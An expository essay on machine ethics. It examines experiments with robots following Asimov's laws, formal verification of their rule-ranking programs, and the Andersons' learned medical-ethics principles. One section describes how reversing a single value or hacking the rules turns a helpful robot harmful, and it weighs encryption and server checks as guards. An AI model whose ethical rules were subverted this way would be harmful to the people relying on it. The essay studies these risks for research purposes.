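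The code occupied only one module, so engineers could replace it without rebuilding the rest. In 2016 Vanderelst and Winfield saw this as an advantage, because different jobs might call for different ethics and users might prefer different settings, but two years later it worried Winfield. Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (2018) describes another experiment with two NAOs, in which one helped the other. Vanderelst and Winfield reversed the sign of a single value, which made the helper seek the worst outcome for the human.

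Winfield concluded that robots should have no ethical settings that users or support engineers can adjust, and that even fixed rules would be vulnerable to hackers. But makers who start with provisional rules should be able to replace them when better ones come along, and whatever lets them do so may also let someone else install worse ones. Winfield came to doubt that safety-critical robots such as driverless cars should make ethical decisions at all. In 2025 Winfield wrote that no ethical robots were yet in real-world use, and that any were unlikely to be for some years.

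### The case against the laws

Asimov based many of his plots on ways his laws go wrong. In *Runaround*, the story that introduced them, a robot called Speedy is caught in a conflict between the laws. According to a Robohub article, Speedy's custodians free it by putting their own lives in danger, so that the first law overrides everything else. The fourth Bristol experiment also relies on the first law taking priority.

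A single law can also conflict with itself. Robohub's *Beyond Asimov* recalls a story in which the robopsychologist Susan Calvin forces a robot to confront a dilemma that destroys its brain. The wheeled robot of 2014 faced a similar conflict when it had two robots to rescue, because its law required it to prevent harm but did not specify which robot to save.

The laws are also vague, both about what counts as harm and about whom they protect. In another of the stories, "The Evitable Conflict", the machines that run the world's economy interpret the first law as protecting humanity as a whole instead of individual people. Programmers have to remove this vagueness before a robot can follow the laws. Vanderelst and Winfield did this by making harm depend entirely on the distance from a table, so their results can't show whether robots could apply the word "harm" as people use it.

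Susan Anderson makes a different objection in *Asimov's “Three Laws of Robotics” and Machine Metaethics*, and again in *The Unacceptability of Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics* (2011). She thinks the laws would be wrong even if a robot could follow them perfectly. Her main example is Asimov's story "The Bicentennial Man", in which bullies order a robot called Andrew to take himself apart. The second law requires him to obey. He can't defend himself without risking harm to the bullies, which the first law forbids, and the third law lets him protect himself only when this doesn't conflict with the other two. He is saved only because a human friend arrives.

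Anderson argues that this is unacceptable whether or not Andrew has moral standing. If he can suffer, is aware of himself or wants to be free, as the story suggests, he probably has moral standing, and the laws make him a slave. If he has none, she turns to Immanuel Kant's argument about animals. Kant thought that people owe nothing directly to animals, but that those who are cruel to them become hard towards other people. Anderson argues that laws that let people abuse a humanlike robot will likewise encourage them to abuse one another. In the story, the bullies go on to insult the man who rescues Andrew.

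The second half of the argument depends on a prediction about human behaviour, which Anderson supports with a scene from fiction. It also depends on how humanlike the robot is, as she acknowledges, so it is weak when applied to an e-puck. But her objection does apply to the second Bristol experiment, in which a human orders a robot into danger without giving a reason and the robot goes. Vanderelst and Winfield count this as a success, which it is by Asimov's laws, but Anderson would say that the robot had obeyed a bad law.

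The Andersons also describe Andrew's predicament in *Robot Be Good*, just after noting that some people have found inconsistencies in the laws. The predicament doesn't illustrate an inconsistency, since the laws give Andrew a clear instruction. In 2016 Vanderelst and Winfield replied only to the charge that the laws can conflict. As they describe it, the Andersons propose a hierarchy of four duties for medical robots: to respect the patient's autonomy, prevent harm, promote welfare and distribute resources justly. When duties conflict, the Andersons change the order from case to case. Vanderelst and Winfield point out that one could reorder Asimov's laws in the same way, so they do not see the duties as "a fundamental advance", especially since the duties cover a narrower field.

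They are right that conflict alone is no reason to prefer one list to another, because any list with more than one item can produce it. But the comparison leaves out how the Andersons decide which duty should prevail, which their program works out from cases that people have already judged. Asimov's laws have a fixed order, and someone who wanted to change it for Andrew's sake would need a reason from outside the laws, such as that bullies have no right to destroy him. The journal version omits the reply and says only that the laws will serve to demonstrate the method.

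Anderson says that when researchers program an ethical theory without claiming that it is the right one, machine ethics becomes "just an exercise in what can be computed". She thinks this is hardly worth doing unless the researchers are practising on one theory to learn how to program ethics in general. The Bristol experiments fit this exception well.

### The slower of two people

In the 2016 paper, Vanderelst and Winfield also tested their robot with two people to rescue. Two robots stood in for the people, one walking to table A and the other to table B, both of which were dangerous. The experimenters left the ethical layer unchanged because it could already handle more than one human by adding their safety scores together.

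Vanderelst and Winfield made one of the humans walk as fast as their robot and the other more slowly, and then swapped the speeds. Both times the robot saved the slower walker, who was farther from danger. The researchers thought that a reasonable rescuer would first stop whoever was closest to danger and then try to stop the other. They had not foreseen the robot's behavior, and they wrote that it "could be regarded as unethical".

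A fast walker may sometimes have been out of reach, since it moved as quickly as the robot. But Vanderelst and Winfield also ran ten trials with both humans set to the same speed. Small random differences made one slightly slower, and the robot still headed for that one.

They explain that the layer looks for the best outcome of a single action. Each time it runs, it predicts where everyone will end up if the robot goes to one place. The human the robot does not block walks on to a dangerous table and scores 0.08, so the choice depends on the score of the human it does block. A slow walker has covered less ground by the time the robot arrives, so it stops farther from its table and scores higher.

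Suppose the robot could stop the slow walker a metre from danger or the fast walker 30 centimetres from it. Blocking the slow walker gives a total of 1.00 plus 0.08, or 1.08. Blocking the fast walker gives 0.62 plus 0.08, or 0.70. A much smaller gap would have had the same effect, because the 0.2 threshold applied to the difference between the best and worst options, and the worst option was usually to block nobody.

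The formula measures distance but not time. If the robot goes elsewhere, a person who will reach a table in ten seconds receives the same 0.08 as a person who will take a minute. A sensible rescuer would block the fast walker and then go back for the slow one, but the layer never scores that plan because it simulates only one destination at a time. The 2014 robot accounted for urgency roughly and by accident, because its simulation looked only ten seconds ahead and so identified a robot close to the hole as in danger before one farther away.

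The 0.75 limit, below which the layer treats the human as in danger, may have been another fault. Vanderelst and Winfield do not mention changing it. If they didn't, a combined score of 1.08 for the two humans would have counted as safe even though one of them had reached a dangerous table. The layer would then have gone back to including the robot's own safety in the total, which would have favoured the slow walker even more because the robot could block it from farther away.

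The fault did not come from Asimov's laws, since a programmer who started from a philosopher's duty to prevent harm and used the same formula would have had the same result. The provisional code was useful because Vanderelst and Winfield had to turn it into a formula, and the fault appeared only when they ran it. They didn't need to believe in the laws to recognise the fault, but the laws alone would not have revealed it, because saving the slow walker breaks the first law no more clearly than saving the fast one. They judged the robot by the ordinary idea that rescuers should help the most urgent case first, which was not in the code.

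The journal version leaves out this experiment, so its readers see only four successes. In 2016 Vanderelst and Winfield took the result as an argument for verification, which could detect unwanted behaviour in the software, and Winfield later worked on a logic-based version of the robot with a proof of its behaviour. A verification program could have found this fault before anyone switched on the robots, but only if someone had first specified that the robot should help the person closest to danger. Nobody had thought to specify this until the robot walked the wrong way.

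## Proving that a robot follows rules its makers do not endorse

A robot that behaves well in five staged runs may still behave badly in the sixth. Winfield therefore began working with Louise Dennis and Michael Fisher, computer scientists who use mathematical proof to check software that makes decisions. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) recreates the hole-in-the-floor experiment as a small simulation. The model checker needed a world with a finite number of states, so the researchers used a five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle, a robot and two humans. At each step the robot could move to any square, and each human had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

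The model checker proved that the robot always reached its destination. It could not prove that the humans never fell into the hole, because sometimes one did. When the hole lay between the robot and a human, the robot had no safe straight path to that human. Dennis and colleagues instead proved the weaker property that a human does not fall in if the robot detects that the human is in danger and that it has a safe path to them. They had not expected this to hold for both humans, since a robot that could reach either might have time to reach only one. It held because, whenever both humans moved at once, the hole happened to block the robot's path to one of them.

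They also verified a rewritten version of the program, not the one that had run on the e-pucks. The new version was in another programming language and ranked humans above robots instead of using weighted scores. Bremner and colleagues later reported that the probabilities calculated from the grid were very different from the experimental results.

### Ranked comparisons instead of a score

For the 2019 paper, Bremner and colleagues gave the robot a new program, designed so that they could prove whether it followed its rules. The setting was much as before, with two NAOs and two objects, A and B, and A was dangerous. The ethical layer still predicted where the robot and the human would end up, but a planner now added the three points on the human's path only if the human would end up too close to danger whichever object the robot went to.

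Earlier versions had fed the distances into a formula and compared the totals. Bremner and colleagues gave this up because people find it hard to see from a total why one action beat another, and because a model checker cannot explore every value of an arbitrary number. Their new program compares the possible tasks in pairs, using three tests in order:

1. The better task leaves the human farther from danger.
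2. If that is a tie, the better task leaves the robot closer to the place where the human ordered it to go.
3. If that is also a tie, the better task leaves the robot farther from danger.

This sequence reproduces the priority of Asimov's laws. The program skips the second test when the human has given no order, and it picks the task that beats all the others.

Two tasks tie if both of their distances meet a threshold. In most of the experiments, the threshold was at least 1.5 metres from danger for the human or the robot, and within half a metre of an ordered destination for obedience. If only one task meets the threshold, it wins. If neither does, the one that comes closer to meeting it wins. Bremner and colleagues added the thresholds so that small changes in the sensor data would not have too much effect on where the robot went.

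Two extra rules, 4a and 4b, settle any ties that remain. When the human is far from danger, 4a favours the task that gives the robot the longest wait at the meeting point, in case it has misjudged how fast the human walks. When the human is close to danger, 4b favours the shortest walk, because a walking NAO may fall over. Both rules are meant to make a rescue more reliable, although their numbering makes them look like further laws.

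Suppose a person has ordered the robot to go to A and is now walking there too. The robot can block the person early, 2.4 metres from A, or late, 1.6 metres from A. Either way, the robot stands half a metre closer to A than the person.

| Test | Block early | Block late | Better task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human's distance from danger (1.5 m is enough) | 2.4 m | 1.6 m | Tie |
| Robot's distance from ordered destination (0.5 m is enough) | 1.9 m | 1.1 m | Block late |
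| Robot's distance from danger (1.5 m is enough) | 1.9 m | 1.1 m | Not reached |

The robot blocks late, which takes it closer to danger, because a person ordered it to go there. Without the order, the middle test no longer applies and the robot blocks early. The result also depends on the thresholds. If the experimenters had required two metres for the human's safety, the robot would have blocked early despite the order, because 1.6 metres would no longer have been enough.

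Asimov's laws give no reason to prefer 1.5 metres to two. Bremner and colleagues acknowledge that the robot's ethical behaviour depends on the thresholds as well as on the rules. They argue that anyone can inspect a labelled threshold and see what it does, which is an improvement on the old formula.

### How near is too near

As in the earlier formula, harm in this program depends only on the distance to an object that the experimenters have labelled dangerous. The object is equally dangerous to everyone and from every side. The program treats every order as a place to walk to, so it cannot represent "leave me alone". The first law is an absolute prohibition, but the program compares options. If every task leaves the human in danger, it picks the one that leaves the human farthest from the object. The law doesn't cover this case, so the programmers supplied a sensible rule of their own.

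Bremner and colleagues also changed the definition of danger between experiments. Four of the five experiments repeated those of 2016, without rules 4a and 4b. In these, a robot was in danger if it came within a metre of object A, and the 1.5-metre threshold allowed for errors in the simulation. The fifth repeated the rescue with the extra rules switched on. For this, they reduced the danger distance to half a metre and the threshold to one metre, so that these rules could "operate properly with our arena size".

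In the ordinary rescue, the two earliest points on the human's path both kept the human safe enough, and the robot chose the earlier one because the robot itself would be farther from danger there. The third law had already determined the choice, so rule 4a would not have changed it. With the smaller danger distance, both points were safe enough for the robot too, so it followed rule 4a and chose the later one because that gave it longer to wait.

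As a result, the robot stopped the human much closer to the dangerous object than before. It also moved directly into the human's path instead of approaching from the side, as it had in the earlier rescues, so this may well have been the better rescue. But someone standing 80 centimetres from A was in danger in four experiments and safe in the fifth, although nothing about A had changed. Under the new definition, the automatic stop would also have halted the stand-in at the edge of the danger zone without any help.

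Bremner and colleagues report a single trial of each experiment, which they describe as representative of several, so that they can go through the robot's log in detail. The log records the stored facts, the rule that applied and the result of each comparison, so a reader can follow exactly why the robot went where it did. But a reader can't tell from one trial how often the rescue fails. In every run the robot walked at about four centimetres a second and the stand-in at about two, so the trials also did not test a human who is as fast as the robot.

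### Checking every combination

The part of the ethical layer that compares tasks is a short program written in the belief-desire-intention style. Its "beliefs" are stored facts, such as that a task is available or that the human is close to danger, and its rules specify what to do when certain facts are present. Bremner and colleagues wrote software that automatically translates this program into a model for the checker. This addressed the main weakness of the 2015 attempt, in which the researchers had rewritten the program by hand.

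The model contains no room or people. Where the program would compare two distances, the model checker instead supplies a result, which can be that the first task is better, that the second is better, or that they tie. It then goes back and runs the program with a different result, until it has tried every combination. With two tasks, there are 216 combinations, because there are three tests with three possible results each, two tie-breakers with two possible results each, and a human who is either close to danger or not.

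In each case the checker tested three properties, one for each law:

- **First law:** the chosen task does not put the human in significant danger, or else the other task would put the human in greater danger.
- **Second law:** if the chosen task leaves the robot farther from its ordered destination than the other task would, then the other task would put the human in more danger.
- **Third law:** if the chosen task puts the robot in more danger than the other task would, then the other task would leave the robot much farther from its ordered destination or the human much closer to danger.

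All three held for two tasks, and each took less than a minute to check on a desktop computer. With three tasks there are three pairs to compare instead of one, which raises the number of combinations to about 2.5 million. Bremner and colleagues stopped the three-task check after a week without a result.

Many of the combinations the checker tried were impossible because they made task 1 safer than task 2, task 2 safer than task 3, and task 3 safer than task 1. Real distances can't form a circle like this. In these cases no task beats all the others, so the program picks nothing. Bremner and colleagues therefore added the assumption that the comparisons never form a circle, and the checks then finished.

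| | Two tasks | Three tasks, with added assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| First law | 43 seconds | 64 hours 10 minutes |
| Second law | 48 seconds | 72 hours 33 minutes |
| Third law | 52 seconds | 76 hours 19 minutes |
| States in the model | 1,192 | 1,708,076 |

With these assumptions, they also proved, in about three days, that the program always picks some task. Without the assumptions, the checker had quickly found a counterexample. They argue informally that the assumptions hold for objects in ordinary space, and note that a monitor on the working robot could detect any violation.

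The proof does not quite cover the program the robot ran. During a rescue the program compared five tasks (the two objects and the three points on the human's path), but the model checking covered at most three. This probably doesn't matter, because the program picks a task that beats each of the others, and a reader can confirm by hand that the three properties then hold for any number of tasks. The model checking is more useful as evidence that the program does choose this way. The proof also covers only the version of the program meant for when the human has given an order, with rules 4a and 4b included, and none of the five reported trials combined an order with those rules.

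The formulas also need checking. The published formula for the third law swaps the human's danger and the robot's danger. As printed, it applies only when the robot has picked a task that is worse for the human than the alternative. The program never does this, so a model checker would pass the formula whether or not the robot protected itself. This is presumably an error in the write-up, since the description in words is correct.

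Bremner and colleagues accept that nobody can show that a robot in an unpredictable world always does the right thing, and aim instead to show that "its actions are taken for the right reasons". If the cameras misplace the human, or the simulation predicts the wrong path, the human can be harmed even though the program violates none of the three properties. The 2019 model also contains no hole for a human to fall into, whereas the 2015 grid, though crude, did contain one, and the checker found that a human could fall into it.

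### Built correctly, or the correct thing to build

Bremner and colleagues write that safety-critical systems need high standards of validation, "preferably formal verification", and that systems able to damage important ethical values should meet the same standards. This treats proof as the best kind of validation. Two of them, Dennis and Fisher, later distinguished verification from validation. In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024), they write that the 2019 proof showed that the program followed the chosen ethical preferences, but did not validate whether those preferences matched the values of the people concerned.

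If the person walking towards A is a technician who has come to repair it, the robot steps into her path, the log records every comparison, and all three properties hold. She may still think the robot's rules are bad because they keep her from her work, and the proof does not show that she is wrong. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) warns of mistakes in both the code and the rules behind it, but the 2019 proof covers only the code.

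The paper's section on the robot trials has "experimental validation" in its title, but the trials don't validate the system in the usual sense. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) defines validation as confirming that the final system behaves as intended in its target environment, often to satisfy outsiders such as regulators. The trials used two NAO robots and a harmless object in an arena, which is not an environment where anyone intends to use the final system.

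Dennis and Fisher suggest that proof can help with validation if developers specify the right answer for particular scenarios and then check that the program gives it. They had done this with software for an uncrewed aircraft that has to make an emergency landing. Its rules ranked harm to people as worst, followed by harm to animals, damage to the aircraft and damage to property. The available landing sites might include an empty field, a field with people in it, a field with power lines, or an empty road. The researchers checked every combination of available sites and confirmed, for instance, that the aircraft would land on the road only if no empty field was available. Because the developers tested the rules against the behaviour they wanted, a badly chosen ranking could fail the check.

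The 2019 paper contains no test of this kind. An obvious one would have checked whether the robot first helps whoever is closest to danger, which the 2016 robot had failed to do. Such tests depend on good scenarios, and somebody has to decide what the right answers are. Dennis and Fisher also doubt that it is enough for the people concerned to read and approve the rules, because they once wrote rules for a smart home that looked right to them but kept it from evacuating people in a fire.

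*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) presents nine rules for a humanoid robot that helps people with diabetes exercise and keep to a diet in a rehabilitation centre. The researchers revised the rules with feedback from outside experts, then built software that enforces them while the robot is running. Under one rule, when a patient stops exercising, the robot normally shows the next exercise after a minute's rest. If the patient has done too few repetitions, it encourages them, or asks how they are if it has already encouraged them. If the exercises have caused a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse.

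These rules are much closer to what a real robot would need than Asimov's are, and people outside the team have examined them. They are still incomplete. The robot looks for physical problems only after it has encouraged the patient, to avoid interrupting sessions needlessly, and De Sanctis and colleagues acknowledge that another part of its software would have to handle severe problems. Expert approval is some evidence that the rules suit the patients, although patients are probably better judges of how much encouragement they want.

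Neither kind of question is close to settled. *Don't fear, the machine ethicists are here* (Scallan, 2026) describes a tutorial in Manchester in November 2026, held alongside a workshop for which Dennis is program chair. One speaker discussed how to choose between moral theories, and another how to turn people's expectations of a machine into precise rules that a program can check.

### "The correct (most ethical) choice"

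Bremner and colleagues adopt Asimov's laws without giving them any particular status. Eleven pages later, they write that model checking lets them verify that their program makes "the correct (most ethical) choice in each case". Taken literally, this contradicts their disclaimer, because a task isn't the most ethical choice just because laws with no special status rank it highest.

"Most ethical" is almost certainly shorthand for "ranked highest by Asimov's laws", since replacing one with the other throughout the account of the proof does not affect the argument. An earlier paper, from 2015, already set out to make sure that a robot takes "the most ethical options". Winfield also acknowledged the robot's limits that year, answering the question of how ethical it was with "not very", according to Robohub.

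The same substitution does weaken the paper's final claim, that it describes what is believed to be the first formally verified ethical robot. The claim would instead describe the first robot formally proved to rank tasks by a version of Asimov's laws. That is still a real achievement, but readers would be less likely to mistake it for a proof of good behaviour. A footnote limits the claim to "a simple laboratory test scenario", which narrows the setting but does not qualify the word "ethical".

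Such a proof does little damage while machine ethics remains, as Winfield put it in 2025, basic research by a very small community of scholars. It would matter more in a sales brochure, where a hospital that read "formally verified" and "most ethical" might reasonably conclude that someone had checked the ethics. The seller would probably leave out the disclaimer, and the technician in front of object A would then have to dispute the decisions of a certified robot.

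A short qualification can make clear that a proof shows only that a robot follows its rules, not that the rules are right. Dennis and Fisher, for example, write of showing that a program always chooses the least unethical action "according to the ethical theory". Drechsler and Plump (2026), in *Formal Raising*, warn readers not to mistake a formal model of ethics for proof that its ethics are correct. Their program ranks properties such as protecting life, telling the truth and protecting privacy. If an attacker asks where someone is, it ranks lying above telling the truth, because protecting life has a priority of 100 and truthfulness only 50. They state that this ordering is an illustration, and that any guarantee holds only relative to the chosen rules and the model of the world.

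If two actions violate the same rules, Drechsler and Plump's program reports that it cannot decide, so that someone can step in or add a rule. They think an arbitrary tie-breaker would give "a false impression of ethical certainty". Bremner and colleagues wanted a definite winner every time, so they used waiting time and walking distance to break ties. That is reasonable when the robot has two equally good ways to block the same person and no time to ask. It would be harder to defend if the robot had to choose which of two people to save and used walking distance to decide.

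### Whether other rules would fit

The case for using a provisional code depends on being able to replace it later. If the software works with any rules, it doesn't matter that the first ones came from a story. Some of the software can clearly be reused. The belief-desire-intention library and the translator for the model checker contain nothing about Asimov, so another programmer could use both to write and verify different rules. Drechsler and Plump keep their rules in a table, separate from the program that compares actions, and write that the program needs no definition of "truth" or "privacy".

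But somebody has to determine whether an action would violate someone's privacy before the program can compare anything. Drechsler and Plump admit that if this first step wrongly classifies a manipulative remark as harmless, the program can reach a formally correct decision that is still inappropriate. In the 2019 robot, the first step is a simulation that predicts where people will walk. Most of the work in making that robot keep promises or respect privacy would be writing a new simulation with new measurements.

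Other parts of the 2019 design also fit Asimov's laws in particular. The planner looks for ways to intercept someone, which is useful because the first law forbids harm through inaction, but would be useless under a code that only forbade causing harm. Bremner and colleagues put the ethical layer between the software that chooses tasks and the software that controls movement because that level suited the ethical code they used. They also note that the method works only for codes that can be expressed as measurements to compare. It could not handle a code that judged actions by their intentions, or one whose order of priorities changed with the situation, at least without further work.

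Even a small amendment would require changes to more than the rules. Suppose the designers wanted the robot to let people take risks knowingly. They would need a measure of what the human knows, but the simulation always assumes that the human doesn't know which objects are dangerous. Editing the ranked tests would not fix this, so the robot would still get in the technician's way. The proof would also need new properties, since the existing three express Asimov's laws. The independence mostly covers the last step, where the program compares predictions that other parts of the system have already made.

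### The same machinery with the opposite aim

Within those limits, changing the rules can be very easy. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2018) fully describe the experiment that worried Winfield. They based it on the shell game, in which a swindler hides a ball under one of several cups, and imagined a player with a robot assistant, Walter, that can see where the ball is. In the laboratory, one NAO robot stood in for the player and another for Walter, and two marked places on the floor served as buttons, one right and one wrong. Only Walter had information about which was which.

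Walter's ethical layer predicted which button the player was approaching and what would happen if Walter stood still, walked to a button or pointed to one. In the helpful version, Walter pointed the player towards the right button whenever the player headed for the wrong one. Vanderelst and Winfield then changed only how the layer valued the outcomes. A competitive Walter went to the right button itself and ignored the player. An aggressive Walter pointed a player who was heading for the right button towards the wrong one, and did nothing if the player was already making a mistake.

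None of the three versions used Asimov's laws, so the experiment is some evidence that the architecture can work with other codes. But all three valued outcomes by the same kind of distance, so switching between them is the sort of change the architecture handles most easily. Vanderelst and Winfield's own aim was to show that a robot able to help someone has to predict what will benefit that person, and that the same predictions are just as useful for harming them. Nallur adds that the change from helping to harming could happen by accident, since even a typing error in the code could completely reverse such a robot's priorities.

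Besides adjustable settings and hackers, Vanderelst and Winfield worry that manufacturers might build in behaviour that exploits their customers, and they cite Volkswagen's diesel emissions scandal. They see no technical remedy, but think that fear of exposure would deter companies and that standards such as BS 8611, a British guide to the ethical design of robots, would help. Hacking worries them most. They argue that robots with explicit ethical rules are especially vulnerable to it because a few rules control so much of what they do.

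The experiment doesn't really establish that last point. It shows how little the designers had to change in a program they had written, but an outsider would first have to gain access to it. An attacker who could rewrite a car's ethical rules could perhaps rewrite its steering software as well. The explicit rules would save the attacker some effort, but nobody has measured how much.

Vanderelst and Winfield propose guarding against hackers by strongly encrypting the rules, or by making the robot contact a secure server to confirm that its rules are genuine. If this check fails, the robot shuts down in a 2016 version of their paper but carries on without its ethical layer in the published version. Shutting down could strand someone who depends on a care robot, while carrying on would let an attacker remove the ethical layer just by blocking the connection. They doubt that encryption or a server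 check would stop hackers prepared to steal the keys, so they call for regulation and legislation.

The proof and the log also offer some protection. If someone reversed the first test in the 2019 program, running the model checker on the altered version would show that the property for the first law no longer held. With two tasks the check takes less than a minute, but someone has to run it, because the original proof doesn't show whether the program has changed since. Bremner and colleagues also want outside investigators to have access to robots' logs, which would help establish what went wrong after an accident. Carmakers have tended to reserve such logs for their own experts.

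Locking the rules, as Vanderelst and Winfield recommend, conflicts with what other researchers want from an ethical layer. De Sanctis and colleagues let people add or remove rules while their care robot is running, and present this as an advantage because patients and circumstances differ. Dennis and Fisher consider systems that learn their users' values over time, and suggest that such a system could check itself again after each change and raise an alarm if its new preferences went against standard ethics. The check would require standard scenarios with answers that people had already agreed on.

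## The medication reminder: using only cases on which ethicists agree

Researchers can use scenarios with agreed answers to produce a robot's rules as well as to check a finished program. In *Robot Be Good*, the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson derive rules from such answers. They think ethicists can supply rules that are right, not just provisional, as long as they are asked about one kind of situation at a time.

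### The case for relying on agreement

*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) starts from particular cases. Ethicists disagree about theory, but in many dilemmas they agree about which considerations matter and what to do. *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents* (Anderson and Anderson) compares ethics to the news, where disasters get more coverage than happier stories. Philosophers likewise spend their time on unresolved questions, which makes it look as if they had never resolved any.

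The Andersons also think people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat them than on how they should treat one another. They don't explain why, but one plausible reason is that many disputes between people concern how far someone may favour their own interests. For example, a nurse may wonder how much of her evening she owes a lonely patient, a question that doesn't arise for a robot because it has no personal time to give up.

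The Andersons think machines should not make decisions where ethicists disagree. In *How Machines Can Advance Ethics* (2009), they accept that this means people will not be able to use machines for everything they would like. Emma's request for a drink divided the poll's respondents, but it is not a counterexample to the Andersons' view, because they could answer that no robot should handle such requests until ethicists agree about them.

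The Andersons defend relying on ethicists' agreement against the view that right and wrong depend on the society or the individual. They say most ethicists reject this view because it would leave nobody able to criticise a society whose majority approved of something terrible. They add that its supporters tend to focus on open questions such as abortion and overlook settled ones such as slavery. The Andersons don't expect a complete ethical theory soon, and want a framework that people can update as they resolve further questions.

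### A patient who refuses an antibiotic

The Andersons build on the work of the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held in 1930 that people have several duties, any of which can give way to a stronger one in particular circumstances. Philosophers call these prima facie duties. Unlike Asimov's laws, they have no fixed order. In the Andersons' example, a man has promised to clean out his elderly parents' gutters today, but a friend whose car has broken down asks him for a lift and reminds him that he owes her a favour. Ross relied on intuition to decide which duty should prevail. A machine has no intuition, and the Andersons don't much trust people's, because people tend to stress whichever duty suits them.

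They therefore borrowed the political philosopher John Rawls's procedure of generalising from intuitions about particular cases, testing the generalisation on further cases, and revising it until it fits. Their innovation was to have a computer do the generalising.

The Andersons' test case was a dilemma that doctors often face. A competent adult has refused a treatment, and the doctor must either accept this or try again to change the patient's mind. Three of Beauchamp and Childress's principles of biomedical ethics apply: the duties to respect the patient's autonomy, avoid harm and do good. The Andersons scored each possible action on each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for full satisfaction, with 0 if the duty is not involved.

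In one case, a patient refuses an antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs. He understands that he risks complications, which are unlikely to be severe.

| Action | Autonomy | Avoiding harm | Doing good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the refusal | +2 | −1 | −1 |
| Try again | −1 | +1 | +1 |

The Andersons say medical ethicists would accept the refusal. Adding up the scores would give the opposite answer, since accepting totals 0 and trying again totals 1. Giving autonomy more weight would fix this case, but the Andersons say they have proved that no fixed weights can capture how the duties interact in general.

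With these scores, the dilemma has 18 possible versions. The Andersons gave a learning program the right answers to four of them, and it produced the rule that a doctor should challenge a refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would cause any harm or forfeit a great deal of benefit. The rule gave the answers they considered correct in the other 14. They think the rule was implicit in ethicists' judgements but that nobody had stated it.

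They took the right answers from Buchanan and Brock's 1989 discussion of similar cases, and believed that bioethicists in general would agree with those answers. The consensus was an informed assumption at this stage.

The scores also depend on judgements that can be harder than the dilemma itself, so two ethicists who agree on the rule could still disagree about this patient. For the Andersons, a refusal is fully autonomous only if the patient understands the situation and is free of outside pressure and of internal constraints such as pain, irrational fear or values that are likely to change. If a doctor regarded this man's objection to medicine as an irrational fear, she would lower the autonomy score, and under the same rule she should then challenge him.

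### From the doctor to the robot

The Andersons first used the rule in an advice program for medical staff, and then in EthEl, a program that reminds people to take their medicine. EthEl has to decide when to remind the patient, when to accept a refusal and when to notify an overseer, such as a doctor or nurse. The Andersons treat notifying the overseer as equivalent to a doctor trying again to persuade the patient.

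The overseer enters the time for each dose, the most harm that missing it could cause, the most good it could do, and how many hours it would take for that harm to occur or that good to be lost. As time passes, EthEl raises the scores for reminding the patient and lowers those for waiting, and it issues a reminder once the rule ranks reminding above waiting. If the patient ignores reminders, the program decides in the same way whether to notify a nurse. It therefore does so quickly when missing a dose would soon cause harm, but may never do so when the medicine offers only a small benefit.

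According to the Great Bend Tribune's *Will your family robot share your family's values*, Vincent Berenz, a roboticist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, helped the Andersons put their program into a NAO, the humanoid robot that the Bristol researchers also used. The Andersons believe their NAO was the first robot to choose its actions by an ethical principle.

Applying the rule for doctors to a robot assumes that calling a nurse is morally similar to arguing with a patient. Calling a nurse is milder in one way, since the nurse can still accept the patient's refusal. But the patient may mind a robot reporting on him more than a doctor asking him to reconsider.

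### How GenEth learns a principle

EthEl started from duties that the Andersons had chosen in advance. GenEth, their later program, works these out in conversation with an ethicist. The project's website, Machine Ethics, outlines the overall method: establish cases with general agreement, identify the features and duties in them, derive a principle that balances the duties, and build it into a machine. GenEth helps with the middle of this process and uses four basic terms:

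- A *feature* is something ethically relevant about an action, such as harm or respect for autonomy. An integer records how far it is present or absent.
- A *duty* is an obligation to minimise or maximise one feature.
- An *action* is represented only by its scores on the duties.
- A *case* compares two actions. GenEth subtracts the scores of the worse action from those of the better one, duty by duty. Subtracting the other way round gives the reversed case, which represents the wrong answer.

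A principle consists of one or more clauses, each setting minimum values for some of these differences. One action is preferable to another if the differences between them meet every minimum in at least one clause. GenEth searches for a principle that covers all of the agreed cases and none of the reversed ones.

Anderson and Anderson demonstrate this with a car that can take control from its driver, a decision in which three duties matter. In case 1, an object is ahead and the driver moves into a clear lane, so the car should leave the driver in control. In case 2, the driver has been drifting in and out of the lane for no visible reason, so the car should take over.

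| | Preventing collision | Staying in lane | Respecting driver's autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1, take control | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Case 1, leave driver in control | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| **Case 1, better minus worse** | **0** | **0** | **2** |
| Case 2, take control | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Case 2, leave driver in control | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| **Case 2, better minus worse** | **0** | **2** | **−2** |

GenEth begins with a principle that treats all actions as equally good. Scores in these cases run from −1 to 1, so differences between two actions run from −2 to 2, and the loosest minimums are (−2, −2, −2). Case 1, which is (0, 0, 2), meets them, but so does its reverse, (0, 0, −2). The program raises the minimums until the reverse no longer passes. Raising the autonomy minimum to −1 is enough, so after one case, an action counts as preferable if it is at most one point worse for the driver's autonomy.

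Case 2 breaks this principle. The right answer, (0, 2, −2), fails because it costs two points of autonomy, while the wrong answer, (0, −2, 2), passes. No single clause can fix this, because any minimums loose enough to admit both right answers also admit the reverse of case 1. GenEth therefore adds a second clause. One action is now preferable to another if either of these holds:

- It is at most one point worse at staying in lane and at most one point worse for autonomy.
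- It is at least one point better at staying in lane.

Case 1 passes by the first clause and case 2 by the second, and both reversed cases fail both clauses.

Later cases can add duties or widen the range of scores. In case 3, the driver is speeding to take a passenger to hospital. This adds duties to keep to the speed limit and to prevent imminent harm to people, although the principle already covers the case. In case 4, a bale of hay lies ahead and a vehicle close behind will hit the car if it brakes suddenly. The ethicist needed scores from −2 to 2 for preventing collisions and harm in this case.

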